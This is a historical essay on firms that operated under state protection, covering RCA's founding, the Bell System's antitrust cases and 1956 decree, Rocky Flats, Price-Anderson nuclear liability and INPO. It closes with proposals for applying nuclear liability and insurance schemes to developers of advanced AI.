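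The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, preferred public ownership, but Congress had shown no interest in it. His officers and GE drafted a contract. Daniels would not sign it unless Congress approved, so GE went ahead without a contract. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), founded that October, took over the stations and staff of Marconi's American subsidiary. Its charter limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting shares, required its directors to be American citizens and allowed a government representative to speak but not vote at board meetings. President Woodrow Wilson appointed Bullard as the representative.

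RCA also needed patents. Courts had held that the triode, the vacuum tube that made radio amplifiers possible, infringed a patent belonging to Marconi's American company, while AT&T held the patent on the triode itself. Neither could make the tube without the other's permission. During the war the navy had avoided this problem by promising to protect its suppliers against patent claims, but the deadlock returned after the war. In January 1920 the navy appealed to GE and AT&T to reach an arrangement for the public good. By the middle of 1921, GE, AT&T, RCA and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had licensed their radio patents to one another.

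They also divided the business. GE and Westinghouse would make radio receivers and RCA would sell them, while AT&T kept most of radio telephony. The navy needed the licences so that somebody could build good equipment, but it had much less need for the markets to be divided. As with the oil quotas that Stigler criticised, there was a cheaper alternative. Licences open to any manufacturer would have ended the deadlock just as well.

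In 1920 the drawbacks of that choice looked small, because the partners expected to earn their money from messages to ships and across the Atlantic. Then broadcasting began, and millions of families wanted receivers. Small manufacturers rushed to build them and found that they needed patents belonging to the pool. The Federal Trade Commission investigated at the request of the House of Representatives and published a report on the radio industry in December 1923. A month later it charged RCA and its partners with creating a monopoly. It dropped the case in 1928, but in May 1930 the Justice Department sued the companies under the antitrust laws.

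The companies could truthfully say that the navy had encouraged both RCA and the patent agreements, but this did not help them much, because a naval officer cannot grant an antitrust exemption and Congress had never passed one. A trial also put their broadcasting licences at risk, because the Radio Act of 1927 barred any firm that a court found guilty of monopolising radio communication from holding one. RCA had already come close to losing its licences in 1931, when the Federal Radio Commission voted three to two to let it keep them after a court ruled against its terms for selling vacuum tubes.

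The defendants accepted a consent decree in November 1932, just before the trial. GE and Westinghouse had to give up their RCA shares and board seats, and the patent licences among the partners became non-exclusive. RCA did well out of the settlement, keeping its factories and the National Broadcasting Company, while its two former owners had to stay out of the receiver business for two and a half years. RCA also continued to collect royalties from most of its rivals until a second antitrust suit led to another decree in 1958.

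### Who controlled whom

The British directors had votes, a veto and the backing of a majority shareholder, whereas Bullard could only speak. The difference was smaller in practice. Bullard's seat gave the navy no way to stop RCA's partners from extending an arrangement made for naval radio into the market for household receivers, but the British government seldom tried to use the powers it had. In 1955 an MP asked the chancellor, R. A. Butler, how often the government had voted its shares over the previous forty years. Butler said the information was not available, according to Hansard (1955). He added that ministers did not interfere in commercial management and had no wish to sell a holding that had been "extremely profitable".

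Those profits help explain the restraint. By quarrelling with Anglo-Persian's managers, the British government would have risked its own dividends and its navy's fuel. The US Justice Department owned no part of RCA and did not buy its radios, so it risked less by acting against the company. It could also remove RCA's owners while leaving the company in business.

RCA's founders had more reason to feel cheated than Anglo-Persian's shareholders did. The Treasury put its assurance to the oil company in writing, and ministers were still following it forty years later. GE gave up a sale at the navy's request but received no written promise that could bind the Justice Department.

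## The Bell System as a regulated monopoly with defence duties, 1913 to 1956

While AT&T was sharing radio patents with RCA, it was also running a far larger monopoly, the Bell System. This consisted of local telephone companies, the long-distance lines that joined them, the manufacturer Western Electric and, from 1925, the research company Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs). By 1956 the Bell System controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

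### One telephone company for everyone

AT&T had already lost its monopoly once, when Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent companies then set up exchanges, many in rural areas that the Bell System had neglected. By 1907 the independents had half of the six million telephones in service, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992). The Bell System refused to connect competing networks to its own, so a shopkeeper in a town with two systems needed two telephones to reach every customer.

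Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted the telephone to be a public utility run by his company (CircleID, 2013). AT&T's 1910 annual report predicted that companies would keep combining until one owner or central organisation controlled every exchange and line. There was a serious argument for a single network, since two sets of poles along the same street cost almost twice as much as one, and each new subscriber makes a network more useful to everyone already on it. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than two. A single supplier can also overcharge, so public commissions would set its prices. By 1920 all but three states had such commissions, and they generally refused to license a company that would duplicate an existing service.

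AT&T kept independent telephone companies off its long-distance lines until they agreed to sell. In July 1913 the Justice Department sued over these methods in the Pacific Northwest, where AT&T had acquired a competitor, Northwestern Long Distance. On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, offered terms in a letter to the attorney general that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would stop buying competing telephone companies, connect non-competing ones to its long-distance lines, and sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company (Broadband Breakfast, *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*). President Woodrow Wilson called it "very gratifying" that the company should volunteer to adjust to "the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

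He had misread the offer. AT&T had promised connections only to companies that did not compete with it, so an independent in a Bell town could remain as isolated as before. The promise to stop buying rivals did not last. Speculators who had bought independents to resell to AT&T complained, and the attorney general decided that Bell could merge local systems after all. The Post Office nominally ran the telephones for a year from August 1918, though Vail kept actual control, and the postmaster general encouraged more mergers. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission, mainly a railway regulator, approved them. By 1934 the commission had approved 272 of the 275 acquisitions that Bell submitted.

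That approval rate does not prove regulatory capture. Most of the mergers deserved approval if one network per town served people better than two, and the citizens of Spokane had voted for theirs. But the commission never set up a telephone office. It left the work to employees scattered through its railway departments, who were badly placed to tell a useful merger from a harmful one.

AT&T's side of the bargain was vague too. The Kingsbury Commitment set no minimum number of people for the company to serve and no deadline for reaching them. In 1945 fewer than a third of American farms had a telephone. Congress eventually offered cheap loans to organisations willing to build rural lines, and service reached 400,000 more farms within ten years. These farm figures come from a 1992 report by the House Judiciary Committee, which criticised the Bell companies throughout and was arguing for a bill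 they opposed, but the figures are hard to dismiss.

### How a commission set the price

Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission adds up what a company spends in a year and allows it a fixed percentage on the capital it has invested:

allowed revenue = annual costs + (permitted return × capital invested)

Suppose a telephone company has invested $500 million in exchanges and wires, spends $60 million a year running them, and may earn 8 percent a year on its investment. (These numbers are invented.) Its allowed revenue is $100 million a year, made up of $60 million for running costs and a $40 million return. With a million subscribers, each pays $100 a year.

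The formula rewards building more than thrift. If the managers find a way to save $10 million a year, the shareholders keep the saving only until the commission's next review, when it will cut the allowed revenue by $10 million. If the managers instead build another $100 million of exchanges, allowed revenue rises by $8 million a year on top of the running costs. If investors will supply the money for 6 percent, the existing shareholders gain $2 million a year.

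This form of regulation also favours research. If a laboratory costs $5 million a year, that sum is added to the company's annual costs, and each subscriber pays $105 instead of $100. Shareholders lose nothing, and no rival without a laboratory can offer the same service for $100. Managers can therefore wait twenty years for a result, which few firms in competitive markets can do.

The weak point in the regulation was Western Electric, which sold equipment to the Bell telephone companies. No commission could regulate it, because it was neither a telephone company nor a utility. If the $100 million of new exchanges would have cost $80 million from a competitive supplier, the Bell System would collect the extra $20 million as Western Electric's profit. Its telephone companies would then also earn 8 percent a year on that $20 million, or another $1.6 million a year from subscribers.

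Congress could have closed this gap in 1934, when it created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to take over telephone regulation. The original bill would have let the FCC control contracts between AT&T and its subsidiaries and require competitive bidding. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, called these provisions "drastic", and Congress replaced them with an order for the FCC to study the matter. The FCC reported in 1939 that Western Electric had inflated its costs through creative accounting, which raised telephone bills.

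However, a Californian investigation found that Western Electric charged 45 percent less than the average independent manufacturer, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric). Both findings could be true, because a factory that supplied nearly the whole country could undercut small makers and still charge much more than its costs. Without competitive bids or full access to Western Electric's books, regulators could not tell how far its prices exceeded its costs.

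### Defence work and the suit of 1949

In the Second World War, Bell Labs helped to invent the Allies' superior radar and worked on about a thousand military projects, from radios for tanks to machines for enciphering messages. The military work continued in peacetime, and by the early 1950s the Bell System was building missiles and managing Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. It soon won a large contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence network. Whatever Bell earned from this work directly, the work also gave it leverage in a tacit bargain with the government. When one part of the government threatened the company, its executives reminded another part how much it depended on AT&T.

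On 14 January 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment. Holmes Baldridge of the Justice Department, who had been chief counsel to an investigation of AT&T in the 1930s, regarded the case as largely his own project. The department wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. AT&T would have kept its half of Bell Labs and acquired the other half from Western Electric.

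On 28 February 1952 the president of Bell Labs, M. J. Kelly, met the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, to ask for help in suspending the case until the Korean War ended. Judge Harold Greene describes the meeting in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983). In March Lovett passed on AT&T's argument that a trial would take key people away from defence work, without having checked whether the trial would need them. The attorney general refused in April, because a delay would amount to "a rather permanent abandonment" of the case. Watzinger and colleagues write that AT&T got its suspension, but Greene and the House committee both record the refusal. The refusal made little practical difference, since the court's file shows no activity between an order to produce documents in autumn 1951 and April 1953.

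By then Dwight Eisenhower was president, and Kelly was an unpaid consultant at the Defense Department while Bell Labs still paid his salary. On 27 June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel, T. Brooke Price, at a resort in West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum of the conversation, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Brownell suggested that AT&T look for practices it could agree to stop "with no real injury" to its business. Soon afterwards Kelly gave the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, the text of a letter urging Brownell to settle without a sale of Western Electric. Wilson signed the letter, telling Brownell that separating the company would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

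Much of this is known because a House antitrust subcommittee investigated the settlement and published its findings in 1959. The Justice Department refused to give the subcommittee any documents on the negotiations, so it used papers from AT&T, the Defense Department and the FCC. This evidence may be unreliable because Price wrote his memorandum more than eight months after the meeting, and because Democrats controlled the House committee investigating a Republican administration. But Price, as AT&T's lawyer, had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing favour for his own files, and Greene used the subcommittee's report to fill gaps in the court record.

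In June 1954 AT&T submitted a list of concessions, chiefly an offer to license its patents for reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had dismissed that idea a month earlier as "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In November he was still pressing for AT&T to sell Western Electric. Price visited the Defense Department's general counsel, who promptly wrote to Barnes to support AT&T. Brownell then put Edward Foote, a lawyer with little antitrust experience, in charge of the negotiations. Foote invited Price to dinner and told him it would be "silly" to take the case to trial.

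Brownell also asked the FCC whether regulation could replace a sale. Its chairman had once been counsel to Ohio Bell, and AT&T spoke to every commissioner before the Justice Department's visit. FCC staff drafted a reply admitting that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and that its resources limited how well it could use its powers. The commissioners deleted both points and told Brownell that existing powers could provide "substantial safeguards". Six months after the settlement, the head of the FCC's telephone bureau acknowledged that it still had no adequate way to judge Western Electric's prices. This looks like regulatory capture, because the commissioners knew about the doubts and removed them from a letter that the Justice Department was about to rely on.

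### The decree of 1956

A federal judge in New Jersey approved the consent decree on 24 January 1956 after a brief hearing, saying he could "unhesitatingly accept" the attorney general's recommendation. The two government lawyers who had directed the case refused to sign it.

| What the government sought in 1949 | What the decree provided in 1956 |
|---|---|
| Sale of Western Electric, divided into three competitors | AT&T kept Western Electric whole |
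| Purchase of equipment by competitive bidding | No bidding, but Western Electric had to maintain proper cost accounts |
| Patent licences for reasonable royalties | Existing patents free, later ones for reasonable royalties |
| No general ban on other businesses | AT&T confined to regulated communications, and Western Electric to equipment for Bell and the government |

Bell's lawyers had suggested the word "maintain" in the clause on accounts, and the company then concluded that its existing accounts already complied. To obey the ban on other businesses, it gave up railway signalling equipment, sound recording, typesetting and a few small mobile-radio operations. Investors seem to have been content. By early 1954 AT&T's shares had gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies, and neither the offer of licences nor the decree caused a lasting fall.

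The free licences applied only to patents issued before the decree, so a patent issued a few weeks after it could still earn royalties. Bell evidently anticipated this, because from the first half of 1955 its pending applications began to move through the patent office more slowly than those of comparable firms.

The House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit". It also learned that the Defense Department had been giving AT&T copies of everything it sent to the investigators, including internal memoranda. Barnes, who had wanted a sale, later defended the outcome, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and open the market to other suppliers. In 1974 Congress responded to this case and later scandals with the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to decide independently whether an antitrust settlement serves the public. The act also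 requires the defendant to disclose most of its contacts with officials about the settlement.

Neither Lovett nor Wilson was in a good position to know how much security the country gained by leaving AT&T whole. Lovett had not tested the company's claim about its staff, and Wilson signed a letter that the company had written for him. The letter described Western Electric as part of a "coordinated organization" on which critical projects depended, and engineers who design a missile do benefit from working closely with the factory that will build it. But the Justice Department had never proposed to break up Bell Labs, and a court could have delayed the sale of Western Electric or exempted its military plants. Either step might have protected defence without abandoning the sale.

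### What happened when the patents became free

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the net sales price, with lower rates for firms that offered useful patents in exchange. Watzinger and colleagues used the sudden change to test whether a dominant firm's patents had been holding back other inventors.

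They counted how often later patents by other companies cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, even if using it costs nothing. They compared Bell's patents with patents that other firms had obtained in the same year and technical class, and that other inventors had cited equally often before 1949. They used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit began, so the suit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

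Until 1954 the two groups of patents attracted almost identical numbers of citations. Bell's attracted more from 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, but the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the group expired. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It received 0.020 more, an increase of 17 percent. That is one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, or more than 900 citations in six years if all 7,820 patents benefited equally. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Citations from these groups rose by 32 percent, while citations from everyone else rose by 6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

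Growth in the fields Bell's patents covered does not seem to explain the rise in citations to them. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, former partners in the radio patent pool, already had a 1932 agreement to share patents with AT&T, and the decree excluded them from the free licences. A fourth company, ITT, had a similar arrangement. If growth in these fields had caused the rise, all four companies should have cited Bell more often too. They did not, although they produced 12 percent of all citations to Bell's patents.

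AT&T accepted a ban on entering other industries on the same day it freed its patents, so a small electronics firm gained both a free licence and an assurance that AT&T would never compete with it. The same comparison helps separate the two effects, because the four excluded companies got the assurance without the new licence and their behaviour did not change. This suggests that the licences were the main cause, though a small firm may have feared competition from AT&T more than General Electric did.

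Almost all of the additional citations came from patents with little connection to telephone equipment. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. A manufacturer could now copy a Bell telephone without paying for the design, but the Bell companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. One witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Bell itself kept filing telecommunications patents at a healthy rate, so a shortage of ideas in the field does not explain the result.

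The researchers' larger claims are less secure. They value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, which assumes that no citing invention would have existed without the Bell patent it cited. They also estimate that patenting rose by about 25 percent in technical categories where Bell held a patent, compared with neighbouring categories where it did not. But the Bell categories had much more patenting to begin with, and the gap started to widen in 1953, before AT&T had offered any licences.

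The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, shows the effect of the lawsuit more than of the decree. In a shorter account for VoxEU, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) write that the suit sped the spread of transistor technology, but that transistor patents do not explain their main result. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to start. He was describing Bell's liberal licensing while the case was pending, when the company had good reason to look generous.

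### Who paid for Bell Labs

In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, including about 1 percent of all the scientists and engineers in the United States. Four of them later won Nobel prizes in physics. Besides the transistor, its researchers produced information theory, the solar cell and radio astronomy. Defenders of the Bell monopoly have a strong case, because a company in a price war would be very unlikely to pay for radio astronomy.

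Bell fits neither Schumpeter's nor Arrow's account of innovation well, because it kept inventing with little to fear from rivals. Rate regulation explains much of its inventiveness, since subscribers paid for its laboratory through their bills and shareholders bore little of the risk. Military customers also kept supplying difficult problems.

The decree ended AT&T's royalties on existing patents and let outsiders use those inventions, but AT&T kept the rest of its protection, including its subscribers, its regulated return and its captive manufacturer. Bell Labs' staff still grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, which suggests that its research did not depend on exclusive rights to the results. Bell's patenting ran slightly below what Watzinger and colleagues would have predicted from other firms in the same fields, and it built on its own earlier patents a little less often, but other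 companies' gains were larger than this loss. The main change was that Bell, barred from other industries, moved its research towards telecommunications.

There is much less evidence on whether Bell Labs needed the telephone monopoly itself. A steady charge on millions of telephone bills was clearly important, but in principle a government could have collected such a charge and paid for research without protecting a manufacturer. However, a legislature might not have kept up the payments for decades as reliably as AT&T did.

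Bell's protection also let it ignore inventions, including its own. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. The historian Mark Clark, quoted in History of Computer Communications, found that AT&T treated any innovation that might affect telephone service "with suspicion". It banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear a call. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948 and lost in 1955. An appeals court overturned the decision the following year because there was no evidence that the cup would harm the network.

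If the 1949 suit had succeeded, AT&T would have kept its telephone revenue and all of Bell Labs, and other manufacturers would have had a chance to sell to the Bell companies. Bell Labs might have worked less well after being separated from Western Electric. The government did not try again to split off Western Electric until 1974, when it brought the suit that led to the break-up of the Bell System.

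## Nuclear contractors and utilities under state protection, 1942 to 2012

AT&T managed the Sandia weapons laboratory under a kind of arrangement that dated from the Second World War. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to build and run the plants that would make plutonium for the first atomic bombs, in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plants and promised to cover DuPont's losses, because nobody knew what an accident might cost.

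After the war, the United States kept its wartime arrangement for making nuclear weapons. The state supplied the site, the money and an indemnity, and a company supplied managers and engineers who worked in secret. Electricity companies later received a different kind of protection when they built reactors. Most of the evidence on how a bargain with the state affects safety culture comes from these two groups of firms.

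### Rocky Flats

From 1952 the Rocky Flats plant, outside Denver, made the plutonium triggers for American nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975 and Rockwell International until the end of 1989. The plant belonged first to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme after the war, and later to the Department of Energy. The agency that owned the plant needed a steady supply of triggers and was also responsible for checking that the contractor made them safely. Few outsiders could check, because the work was secret.

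On 6 June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The department suspended plutonium work that November. In the summer of 1992 staff were still resolving safety problems before a restart, according to *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous-waste and clean-water laws, and paid an $18.5 million fine. The investigation had covered pollution of two streams that fed the water supplies of four Colorado cities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *$20-Million Fine, Plea Deal Reported on Nuclear Weapons Plant Wastes*. Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* reported that environmentalists said the fine was smaller than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the nuclear weapons plant.

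By August 1991 a grand jury had decided to indict Rockwell, its successor EG&G, five Rockwell managers and three from the Department of Energy. The jurors learned only later that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain for nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). In their own report, the jurors accused the department and Rockwell of conspiring to break environmental laws (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992). They alleged that Rockwell had illegally burned hazardous waste over nine years, although the company and the department had reported in 1985 that the incinerator was out of use, according to *The secret's out* (High Country News). The US attorney in Colorado rejected the report for lack of evidence, so no court tested these claims.

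A House subcommittee also thought the government had been too lenient. It complained that the settlement protected Rockwell and its workers from further federal and state prosecution, and that the Department of Energy had failed to control its contractors (*Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*). The Justice Department conceded that it had not handled the case perfectly but denied any improper influence (*Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*, Los Angeles Times).

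Secrecy made the violations easier to hide. The effect of the indemnity is harder to establish, because it covered claims for nuclear damage, while Rockwell's crimes concerned waste and water. But the government would pay if plutonium from the plant harmed the neighbours, so managers had one less reason to spend money on preventing leaks. Rockwell may also have benefited from doubt about whether ordinary law applied. Government lawyers argued that nobody could enforce the Clean Water Act at a federal site regulated under the Atomic Energy Act, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*.

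In 1988, a year before the raid, Congress raised the contractors' indemnity from $500 million to $9.43 billion and made it compulsory in every Energy Department contract that carried a nuclear risk, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). In exchange, the department could now fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, a penalty it could use without closing a plant. However, Congress exempted seven named organisations and automatically cancelled the fines of non-profit educational institutions. It removed both privileges in 2005, but a non-profit contractor's fines still cannot exceed its fees for the year.

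After the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, also ordered that just over half of a contractor's performance bonus depend on safety, health and the environment. Until then, a manager who stopped production to fix a leak could expect to lose money for the company.

### The promoter that was also the regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies possess and use nuclear material, and build reactors, under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The commission was supposed to both make reactors safe and start a nuclear power industry. These aims conflicted whenever a safety requirement would delay a plant. At public hearings in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems.

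Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research, promotion and the weapons plants. Rocky Flats therefore stayed under the agency that promoted nuclear energy and had no outside nuclear regulator. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations.

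Even for civilian reactors, separation achieved less than its supporters had hoped. Much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, which had promoted reactor construction, and they kept the habits they had learned there. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

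### From federal indemnity to a shared pool

Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors unless somebody limited what they could lose in court. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each reactor owner to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million. The federal government would pay the next $500 million of damage. The act capped total liability at $560 million, however much harm an accident did.

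Victims also gained, because they could claim from the reactor's owner without working out which supplier was at fault. From 1966, victims of a severe radiation release had to prove only their injury, the amount of their loss and that the radiation was the cause.

The liability cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1982 while prices rose and reactors grew larger. In 2019 dollars, it fell from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC.

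In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity with money from the industry. If an accident at any large reactor cost more than its owner's insurance, the owners of all large reactors would share the excess, up to $5 million for each reactor. When the NRC licensed the eightieth such reactor in November 1982, the pool reached $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, so the two together covered $560 million and the federal government no longer owed anything. Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, adjusted for inflation from then on.

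The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the limits now in force:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Pool: up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on pool payments, if needed | About $0.75 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident causes $4 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the remaining $3.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, at about $36.8 million each. A company with ten undamaged reactors owes $368 million. It can spread the payment over two years, because the law limits the annual charge to $24.7 million per reactor. If the damage is $20 billion instead, the insurers and the pool together pay about $16.3 billion, and victims have to ask Congress for the other $3.7 billion.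 Congress has committed to consider such a request but not to grant it.

For large reactors, the government covered damage beyond what the industry paid only until 1982, and only up to a ceiling. Some accounts, including *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nevertheless describe the government as a third layer that pays whatever the industry does not, and the 2026 paper uses this version as a model for AI insurance. Something like the 1957 arrangement survives for reactors of less than 100 megawatts, which stay outside the pool. Their owners buy less insurance, and the government covers the rest up to the old limit of $560 million.

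Every extension of the Act has given Congress a chance to reconsider its terms. In a 2021 draft of their report, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended extending it for ten years, so that Congress could soon respond to new kinds of reactor. In 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065, so the industry does not have to ask for renewal until then. Parliament's power over the East India Company came mainly from the company's need to ask for renewal.

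### Does the cap make operators careless?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, and it does have value to reactor owners. The owners' own estimates of the off-site cost of their most extreme hypothetical accidents range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. In the worst of these cases, the insurance and the pool would cover less than a third of the damage. Taxpayers or victims would bear the rest, a risk the owner has never had to pay for.

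A cap on liability does not necessarily make owners take less care. A small utility would go bankrupt before its liability reached a cap of several billion dollars, so the cap does not change how much it could lose. Owners can also suffer large losses without any lawsuits. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who left the area, but cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million and took some 12 years. The cap did not limit the cleanup cost, so owners still had a strong reason to prevent a meltdown.

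The pool probably affects incentives more than the cap does. In the example above, the company whose reactor failed pays the same $36.8 million as a company that did nothing wrong, so it bears only about one percent of the public damage unless its insurers later raise its premiums. But each company can also lose money if another company's reactor fails, so companies might monitor each other's reactors.

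Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, argues that it did. He calls the pool "a suicide pact" and says it led the industry to create its own inspectors after Three Mile Island. But the pool had existed since 1975, and owners formed no such body until after the accident. Their exposure was also small. In 1979 the pool could charge at most $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to trigger a charge.

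In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, argues that premiums paid in advance can change a company's behavior, while a bill that arrives only after an accident is too remote to change it much. He also reports that private insurers took reactor risk more seriously than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, compared with once in 20,000 in the government's main study. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Still, insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, even though the same insurers covered the plant and already monitored their customers.

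### INPO

The owners of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors visit every plant, compare it with the best in the industry and give the managers a confidential assessment. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

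Nuclear plant owners feared losing public support. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", because one bad operator could bring new rules, delays and closures for everyone. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relied mostly on embarrassing chief executives, who disliked hearing that their plants were among the worst, especially from people who knew how to run one.

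When embarrassment failed, INPO could go further. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, a utility's managers ignored repeated warnings, so INPO took its findings to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. INPO could not have done this alone, since the board had to worry that the NRC would keep the plant shut. Rees and Neil Gunningham concluded that the industry's self-regulation depended on a continuing threat of stricter government rules.

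INPO membership is voluntary in name only, because an owner who left would lose insurance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require owners to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion. The only seller of this insurance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its customers. It insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Unlike the 1975 pool, it charges in advance, and the owner of a poorly run plant pays higher premiums every year.

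Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and none has had another accident like the one in 1979. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. These results are encouraging but don't prove that INPO was responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience. INPO covered the whole industry, so there were no plants outside it for comparison.

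Plant owners depended on each other's reputations, which also gave them a reason to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. INPO also normally keeps its assessments confidential. Operators speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, but the public has to trust that INPO will act on what they say. Secrecy at Rocky Flats was more dangerous, because bad news there went mainly to a department that needed the plant's output.

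INPO's position is now less secure. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Many of the new reactors are also small enough to fall outside the insurance pool, so an accident at one would bring the established owners bad publicity, but they would not have to help pay for it. Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but if Gunningham and Rees were right, that culture is partly a result of the inspections.

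### Using the nuclear precedent for AI

AI labs now want protection from lawsuits too. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout applied the nuclear precedent to them, proposing that the developers of the most capable models be solely liable for a defined class of AI catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove fault. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

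He argues for compulsory insurance partly because the firm that leads a technological race may be the one that most underestimates the danger, since firms that saw it more clearly would have slowed down. A premium makes that firm pay for an outsider's estimate of the risk before anything goes wrong. He defends the cap on damages by arguing that no firm can pay an unlimited amount anyway. He expects that raising the cap above about $200 billion would make firms do less work without making them more careful.

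For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government indemnify developers and charge a fee for each training run. He wanted to avoid a mistake in the nuclear scheme, where the fee for federal indemnity depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. Under his plan, the fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers.

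In a more specific 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring a few leading labs to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and barring them from using their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. After talking to insurers, he doubted that they would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage the labs to form a mutual like the nuclear one, and to threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if they refuse. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

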